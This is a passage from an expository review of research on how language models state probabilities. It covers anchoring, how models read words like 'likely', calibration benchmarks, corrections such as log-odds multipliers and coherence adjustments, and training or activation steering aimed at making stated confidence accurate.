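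Wang and colleagues argue that a model asked for a single guess overlooks the alternatives, and that having to divide a fixed total makes it assign confidence more carefully. When they dropped the requirement that the probabilities add up to one, GPT-4.1's Brier score worsened from 0.163 to 0.236, but dividing each probability by their total improved it to 0.159. Qwen3-4B scored 0.199 after this rescaling, clearly better than the 0.247 it scored when it had to make the probabilities add up itself. So simple division can replace much of the careful assignment. On open-ended questions, however, the rescaled probabilities were worse at separating GPT-4.1's right answers from its wrong ones.

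Jhang found something similar with three options that covered every possibility. The average error was 8.7 percentage points when models were told to make the probabilities add up to 100%, and 7.4 when they answered without that instruction and a program rescaled the results. Even with the instruction, the models' totals averaged 102.6%. Asking about each option in a separate call gave an average error of 7.0 points, not significantly different from 7.4.

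### Several estimates of one probability

A user can also ask for several estimates of the same probability, each with a weight for how plausible it is. Jhang illustrates this with a question about a man called Tomasz, who spends nearly every weekend hiking with a camera and a notebook of bird species. GPT-6.1 Sol had to judge how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, it answered 2%. Asked for five weighted estimates in a separate call, it gave these:

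| Estimate | Weight | Estimate × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.600 |
| 3% | 0.15 | 0.450 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.500 |
| Weighted average | | 1.925% |

The result is almost the same as the single answer. With equal weights, the average would have been 2.3%.

These five numbers are not independent samples, because GPT-6.1 Sol wrote them in one reply and each could depend on the ones before it. They rise steadily from 0.5% to 5% and look more like a range around 2% than five separate attempts at the question. If 2% is badly wrong, all five are likely to be wrong in the same direction. The closest human comparison is a person who makes a second guess immediately, with the first still in mind.

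In a preregistered experiment with 1,280 evaluation units, Jhang tested whether such lists improve answers. The same four smaller models solved problems that required Bayes' rule and problems that asked for an average over two groups. The averaging problems had two versions. In one version, for example, 60% of patients belong to a group with a 50% success rate and 40% to a group with a 40% success rate, so the overall success rate is 46%. The other version would give the failure rates, 50% and 60%, and still ask for the chance of success. The table shows average errors in percentage points and the gap between a model's answers to the two versions.

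| Request | Error on Bayes problems | Error on group problems | Gap between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Short arithmetic first | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights made all three measures worse by 2 to 4 points. Applying the weights had little effect, since the results changed by less than 0.07 points when Jhang averaged the estimates from the same replies equally instead. The request for weights must therefore have changed the estimates that the models wrote, but the experiment doesn't show why.

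The large apparent benefit of lists of estimates on the group problems comes almost entirely from one model, Gemma 4 26B, which was off by more than 31 points when it gave a single number. The other three models were almost exactly right when they gave a single number, and weighted estimates raised their error by 2.8 points.

The finding that reweighting hardly matters may not apply to stronger models. In an earlier development test on Bayes problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5's error was 0.88 points with its own weights and 5.89 with equal weights. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the error rose from practically zero to 1.49. These models probably worked out the right answer before writing the list, then gave it most of the weight and filled the rest of the list with less likely numbers.

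Results also differed between models in the main experiment. In one task, a model read how a situation had turned out and then had to say how likely that outcome was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one number raised gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4.

### Reasoning before the number

Short arithmetic reduced the error on Bayes problems from 5.05 points to 0.76. If the error came from sampling, the same reduction would take about 44 times as many samples. Calculation is a much simpler explanation because the problems, like Filbry and colleagues' protein task, state every figure the model needs.

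The kind of reasoning a user asks for can also change a model's estimate. In a smaller exploratory test, Jhang told models to write down a starting probability, the shift due to the evidence and a final estimate. On Bayes problems, this lowered the error of Nemotron 3.5, a model with 120 billion parameters, from 24 points to 17, but raised GPT-4o mini's from 16 to 25.

Sampling theorists propose that people anchor because their chains of samples stop too soon. If the same is true of language models, longer reasoning should also weaken anchoring. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with seven models and management scenarios that sometimes contained an irrelevant number. Answers shifted towards the number by an average of 16% of the answer scale, and the shift did not reliably shrink when models reasoned for longer. However, the range of reasoning lengths was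 limited. GPT-5.1 used only about 117 reasoning tokens per answer, regardless of how many it could have used.

Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five problems that tested for it, but only by about a tenth. With so few problems, the reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

### Why studies of anchoring disagree

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about whether reasoning reduces anchoring. Jhang cites work by Takenami and colleagues, who found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations. But Lou and Sun found that stronger GPT models remained anchored even when the prompt told them to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

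Jhang's own results vary just as much. Models estimated factual quantities after seeing a random number that was either 1.5 times the true value or two thirds of it. On an index where 0 means no effect and 1 means answers moved in full proportion to the number, Qwen3-8B scored 0.95 and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04. Asking for five weighted estimates lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were hardly affected, although GPT-6.1 Sol could apparently recall many of the answers.

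Such differences can come from the set-up of an experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers into 2,430 versions of the same experiment, all of which a researcher could defend. On a similar index, people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6, but the models' scores ranged from below zero, where answers move away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher who ran only a few of these versions could find strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

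Some of the variation may depend on how sure a model is. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist an anchor when they are confident, even if wrong, but follow it when they are unsure, even if right. Smith and Vul's model of the bouncing ball likewise gives prior expectations more weight when simulations are less certain.

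Anchoring in a language model doesn't require sampling, because an anchor can change the model's probabilities before the software picks a token. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) told six small, older models that a roulette wheel had landed on a low or a high number, such as 10 or 65, and then asked about percentages of countries in the United Nations. The study calculated the probability that each model assigned to every whole percentage from 0 to 100, instead of collecting written answers. The average of this distribution was usually higher after the high number, but the size of the difference varied greatly between models.

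### Words instead of numbers

When a model answers "it will probably rain", the reader has to guess the probability. No sampling theory directly covers how people turn words like "probably" into numbers, but if people learn these words from the uses they remember, the same word may imply a different probability to a reader than to a model trained on different uses.

*'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI* (Kejriwal, 2026) describes a study in *npj Complexity* that compared the percentages people and language models attach to probability words. People and models tended to agree on extremes such as "impossible" but diverged sharply on words such as "maybe". A model might write "likely" for an 80% chance, while a reader takes it to mean about 65%. Models' percentages also often shifted when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English, and became more rigid when "he" changed to "she".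 Kejriwal suggests that models may average over conflicting uses of a word in their training data, while people rely more on context and experience.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, found closer agreement between models and people. They asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what percentage each of 11 probability expressions stands for, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and matched the human averages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

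The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Some people place this word near zero and others near 50%. The models also gave most other expressions higher percentages than people did, notably "unlikely" and "improbable". "Likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% for people and about 96% for the models, so the models' figures for the two words are about 5 points higher than people's on average, with more of the excess on "unlikely". The typical gap for "likely" is therefore much smaller than the 15 points in Kejriwal's example. The evidence that models inflate negative words more than positive ones is only suggestive (p = 0.05).

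Asking for an explanation made most models' percentages more consistent but did not make them match people's. For the word "possible", it made the percentages from several of the stronger models less consistent, perhaps because their explanations covered more than one meaning.

Misreadings of this size matter little for most words. If a model's probability is well calibrated and the reader is off by d, the average Brier score rises by d². A 5-point error adds 0.0025, while the 14-point gap for "possible" adds about 0.02. But the errors mostly go in one direction, so a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will tend to think the risk is lower than the model's estimate.

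Some models don't use probability words consistently. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a percentage, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what percentage that word stands for. The second percentage differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models, including GPT-5.4 nano, were off by more than 26 points on average, which is worse than the 25 they would have averaged by answering 50% every time.

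## Can a model's stated probabilities be corrected or trained to be accurate?

Two models can answer equally well but differ widely in how far a user can trust their stated confidence. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state their confidence in every answer as a percentage. Some questions required arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something almost nobody could know, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

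Besides Brier scores, they report calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted a model's answers into ten bins by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The last column of the table shows the Brier score each model would get if it always stated its average accuracy as its confidence.

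| | Right answers | Calibration error (points) | Brier score | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 6.7 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 5.3 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 9.6 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
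| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, although the calibration gap between it and the leaders was no bigger than the variation between runs. The contrast is clearer between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They got almost the same share of questions right, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error was twice as large, and its percentages were no more useful than giving the same percentage for every question. The study does not cover models released in the second half of 2026.

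Five of the 15 models had a worse (higher) Brier score than the 0.1875 that someone would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%. One of the five, Claude Opus 4.1, still gave percentages that contained some information. It scored 0.191, but it answered 67% of the questions correctly, and always stating 67% for the same answers would have scored 0.220.

Poor calibration and guessing are different faults. Guessing means answering a question instead of admitting ignorance. Suppose two models each face 100 four-option questions and know none of the answers. One picks at random every time and states 25% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it always guesses. The other declines 90 questions and picks at random on the remaining ten, stating 95% confidence. It guesses far less often, but its calibration is much worse. *Confidence Bench* can't measure guessing, because it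 scores a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Refusals also don't always show that a model knows its limits, since most refusals on the book questions were about copyright.

Measured calibration also depends on how researchers ask for the confidence and mark the answers. DeepSeek Flash, one of two models that Meyer and colleagues tested on trivia, got 91% of the questions right. Its Brier score was 0.042 when it wrote its confidence along with the answer. When asked separately how likely the same answer was to be right, it stated 78% on average and scored 0.132, worse than the 0.083 it would have got by always stating 91%. Rewording this separate question without changing its meaning changed both models' ratings by 4 to 8 points on average. Automatic marking had also counted seven right answers as wrong because of differences such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". Such errors make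 a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If a person's or a model's estimates are off in a known way, a user can reverse the error. In the Bayesian sampler, an event with probability p gets an average estimate s of (Np + β)/(N + 2β). Solving for p gives

p = ((N + 2β)s − β) / N

With five samples and β = 1, the formula corrects an average estimate of 0.786 to 0.9, but it corrects an estimate of 0.9 to 1.06, which is not a possible probability. The sampling model cannot produce an estimate above 0.86 with these settings, so a stated 0.9 must have come from some other process. The language models that Dai and Wang tested gave ratings of 90, 95 or 100 most often, so the formula would not suit them.

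The formula also works better on averages than on single estimates. Someone who recalls five rainy days out of five estimates 86%, and the formula turns this back into 100%, removing a sensible allowance for the small sample. If all true probabilities are equally likely, correcting her estimates this way worsens her average Brier score from 0.190 to 0.200. Averaging many independent estimates cancels most of the chance error but leaves the pull towards 50%, so the formula then improves accuracy by reversing that pull.

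A more flexible correction multiplies the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant a. This is the same as

corrected p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

The result stays between 0 and 1. A multiplier above one moves estimates away from 50%, which suits a forecaster who hedges, while an overconfident forecaster needs a multiplier below one.

| Stated | Inverted sampler (N = 5, β = 1) | Log odds × √3 | Log odds × ½ |
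|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64% | 67% | 55% |
| 78.6% | 90% | 90.5% | 66% |
| 90% | 106% | 98% | 75% |
| 95% | 113% | 99.4% | 81% |

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a forecasting system whose language models hedged too much. In one reasoning trace, about whether a swimming record would stand, the model lowered its estimate from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. In their other example, the model gave a bond index a 60% chance of rising, and the index rose. This example is less convincing because the estimate is close to the index's past rate of increase, which the trace includes: it had risen in about 61% of past months.

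The system's averaged forecasts are more accurate when it corrects for hedging. On a set of questions about future events, the average of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Alur and colleagues compared four corrections, two of which are in the table: the log-odds multiplier, which gave the best scores, and isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls as stated confidence rises.

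| Correction | Fixed in advance at √3 | Fitted on the same question set | Fitted on a different question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds multiplier | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

Fitting the multiplier on different questions from those used to test it roughly halved its benefit, and doing the same with isotonic regression almost eliminated its benefit. A fixed multiplier of √3 (about 1.73), taken from earlier theoretical work, did nearly as well as the best fit. The best multiplier for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, was 1.72.

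But the fixed value doesn't suit every forecaster. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied it to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search, and the Brier score got 1.7% worse. They corrected single forecasts, whereas the earlier study corrected averages of ten. That difference would matter if each forecast contains a lot of chance error, as in the Bayesian sampler, but the two studies also used different models and search tools. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, list calibration on questions unlike earlier ones as an open problem in the field.

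Overconfidence at the top of the scale needs another method. When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in Dai and Wang's study, it was right 79% of the time. No multiplier can change a probability of 100%, because the odds at 100% are infinite. A user with enough past answers can replace 100% with 79%, and isotonic regression does much the same for the whole scale. But such a correction gives every answer rated 100 the same new number, so it can't show which 21% are wrong.

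### Making related estimates agree

A user without past answers can still look for contradictions. She can ask for the probabilities of an event, its complement and its combinations with other events, then replace the estimates with the coherent set that requires the smallest total squared change. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, so the nearest coherent pair is 45% for both.

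If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both estimates improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first estimate was already right and gets worse, while the second goes from 20 points too high to 15. The total squared error is guaranteed to fall in both cases, because the true probabilities are coherent and moving the estimates to the nearest coherent set never takes them further from any coherent set. But the guarantee applies only to the total error, and the user may care about just one of the estimates.

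Suppose rain has a 10% chance, made up of 8% with wind and 2% without. The table starts from the Bayesian sampler's average estimates with five samples and β = 1. The estimates for the two parts add up to 14.3 percentage points more than the estimate for rain, so the correction subtracts a third of the excess from each of them and adds a third to the estimate for rain.

| | True chance | Estimate | Nearest coherent set |
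|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with wind | 8% | 20.0% | 15.2% |
| Rain without wind | 2% | 15.7% | 11.0% |
| Rain | 10% | 21.4% | 26.2% |

The total squared error falls from 0.046 to 0.039, but the estimate for rain gets worse. All three estimates were too high, and checking for coherence alone can't show that. Asking about a dry day wouldn't help, because the sampler's average estimate for it is 78.6%, which adds up to 100% with the estimate for rain. The method works best when related estimates err in conflicting directions, or when someone overestimates the probability of both an event and its complement, as people did with the 2020 election.

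GPT-5.1 made large errors that this method can detect. When Yuan and colleagues asked it about an event and its complement separately, the sum of the two forecasts typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent set lowered the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts itself made them coherent but less accurate, raising the score by 4%.

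Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to produce new forecasts from the existing ones and the reasoning behind them. This removed 82% to 90% of the incoherence and lowered the Brier score by 9.3%. Averaging ten forecasts of the same event lowered the score by 6.6%, and the difference between the two reductions could be due to chance.

Most of the gain in accuracy probably came from the reasoning rather than coherence. Without the reasoning, the trained model lowered the score by only 2.7%. The gain was 9.7% when the researchers dropped coherence from the training goal, and 8.9% when they supplied ten forecasts of one event instead of forecasts of related events. The test questions were newer than the training questions, so the method carries over to new events. But both sets came from the same sources, and nobody has shown that the method works for new kinds of question.

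### Rewarding honest confidence

Training could make the stated number better in the first place. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for right answers and ignore its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when c = p, where it equals p². With a 60% chance of being right, a model earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and 0.24 by stating 95%. Without the first z, only the penalty would remain, and a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues report that this training substantially improved calibration, including on kinds of questions the model had not trained on, while ordinary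 training made calibration worse.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the same idea to token probabilities. Their loss, which training tries to reduce, is

Σ qᵢ × (z − i/100)², summed over i = 0 to 100

where qᵢ is the probability that the model writes i as its percentage. If it would write 90 with probability 0.7 and 40 with probability 0.3, and its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.615. Shifting probability from 90 to 40 reduces it. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its chance of being right.

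Li and colleagues trained small models on one set of multi-step factual questions and also tested them on four other sets. Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error fell from 48 points to 4 on the kind of question used in training, and its average error on the other four sets fell from 23 to 13. Among those four, its error fell from 19 to 4 on trivia but only from 15 to 14 on questions that required an implicit strategy. Qwen 2.5 7B improved less, from 63 to 42 on the kind used in training and from 31 to 25 on the others.

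### Why models get stuck on high numbers

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain why rewards often fall short. Before such training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and their wrong answers also clustered at a few high numbers. Reinforcement learning rewards only what the model tries. The average push towards writing a number i is

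qᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

where uᵢ is the average reward for writing i and ū is the model's average reward overall. A model that writes 30% once in a thousand answers will therefore hardly learn to use it, even where 30% would be right. ConfTuner considers every number at once, but the same formula describes its training, so rare numbers should catch on slowly there too.

Training with Damani and colleagues' reward mostly taught Qwen3-8B to vary its stated confidence among high values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was less than 10% lower.

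Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra training stage before the model is trained with rewards. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the share of right answers and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40% of the answers are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, which still average 40%. The researchers then select equal numbers of answers for every target, so that training covers the whole scale. The model learns confidence from all the selected answers but reasoning only from the right ones.

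They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics alone and tested it on both mathematics and general questions:

| Training | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, general questions | Brier score, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 47 | 0.452 |
| Reward for right answers | 32 | 52 | 0.503 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 14 | 31 | 0.311 |
| CalibSFT | 14 | 25 | 0.292 |
| CalibSFT, then reward with Brier penalty | 9 | 18 | 0.232 |

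Calibration also improved on new topics, but by much less. On general questions, the model trained with the Brier penalty scored worse than 0.25, the Brier score it would have got by always stating 50%. Adding CalibSFT improved the score to just under 0.25. CalibSFT also reduced calibration error on both kinds of questions for the four other reward methods that Wang and colleagues tried.

### Teaching a model how much its answers vary

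Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if a model could state in one reply what ten answers would show. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered an attempt to train this ability into Gemma 3 4B, a model that gave nearly maximal confidence to 98% of its trivia answers. The model answered each of 2,000 questions ten times. Cacioli then trained it to state a confidence for each question, ranging from 5% if none of the ten answers was right to 95% if all were.

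The preregistered version failed. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the questions where the model's most common answer was right. Almost all of these had a target of 95%, so the model learned to state 95% regardless. Its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 51% of the time, down from 55%, and its accuracy fell by almost 8 percentage points.

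In an exploratory second attempt, Cacioli included all 2,000 questions, and the 51% rose to 77%. A control model trained on randomly shuffled targets stayed at 50%. The successful model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Its "95%" answers were right 77% of the time and its "5%" answers 22% of the time, so it would be more accurate to read them as 77% and 22%. Accuracy on trivia again fell by about 8 points. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge that was not part of the training, the model gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones only 62% of the time, compared with 54% before.

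Despite the paper's title, these targets measure accuracy rather than consistency, so setting them requires the correct answers. A model that answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten when asked for Australia's capital is consistent, but its target would be 5%.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train models to express how consistent their answers are. They draw ten answers to each question, measure how often the others don't contradict a given answer, and add a phrase to that answer to reflect the result. An answer compatible with 60% of the others gets "likely", and one compatible with more than 90% gets "certain". They then score how well a model's phrases match the variation in its answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Training raised OLMo 2 13B's score from 0.52 to 0.78, and the model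 scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two sets of factual questions not used in training. The share of right answers fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

This kind of training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and it seems to transfer well between sets of short factual questions. But the model that always answers "Sydney" would learn to report certainty in that wrong answer.

### Steering the number from inside

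Miao and Ungar tried to correct small models' stated confidence using the accuracy signal they had found in the models' activations. For each question, a program converts this signal to a target percentage. While the model writes its confidence rating, the program adds the direction for stated confidence to the activations, scaled by the amount that should produce the target. The model solves the problem in a separate run, so the steering can't affect its answer.

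On mathematics problems, this steering reduced Mistral 7B's calibration error from 35 points to 3, Llama 3.1 8B's from 15 to 4, and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 36 to 11. The steering adds no knowledge, since the program already has its target number before the model writes anything, and a user with access to the activations could read that number directly.

A steering direction found with mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on other subjects. On MMLU, for example, it could move Llama's average confidence anywhere from 4% to 76%. But an adjustment improves calibration only if the target is right. Miao and Ungar measured the improvement in calibration only on mathematics, so it remains unclear whether the accuracy signal would supply good targets for other subjects.
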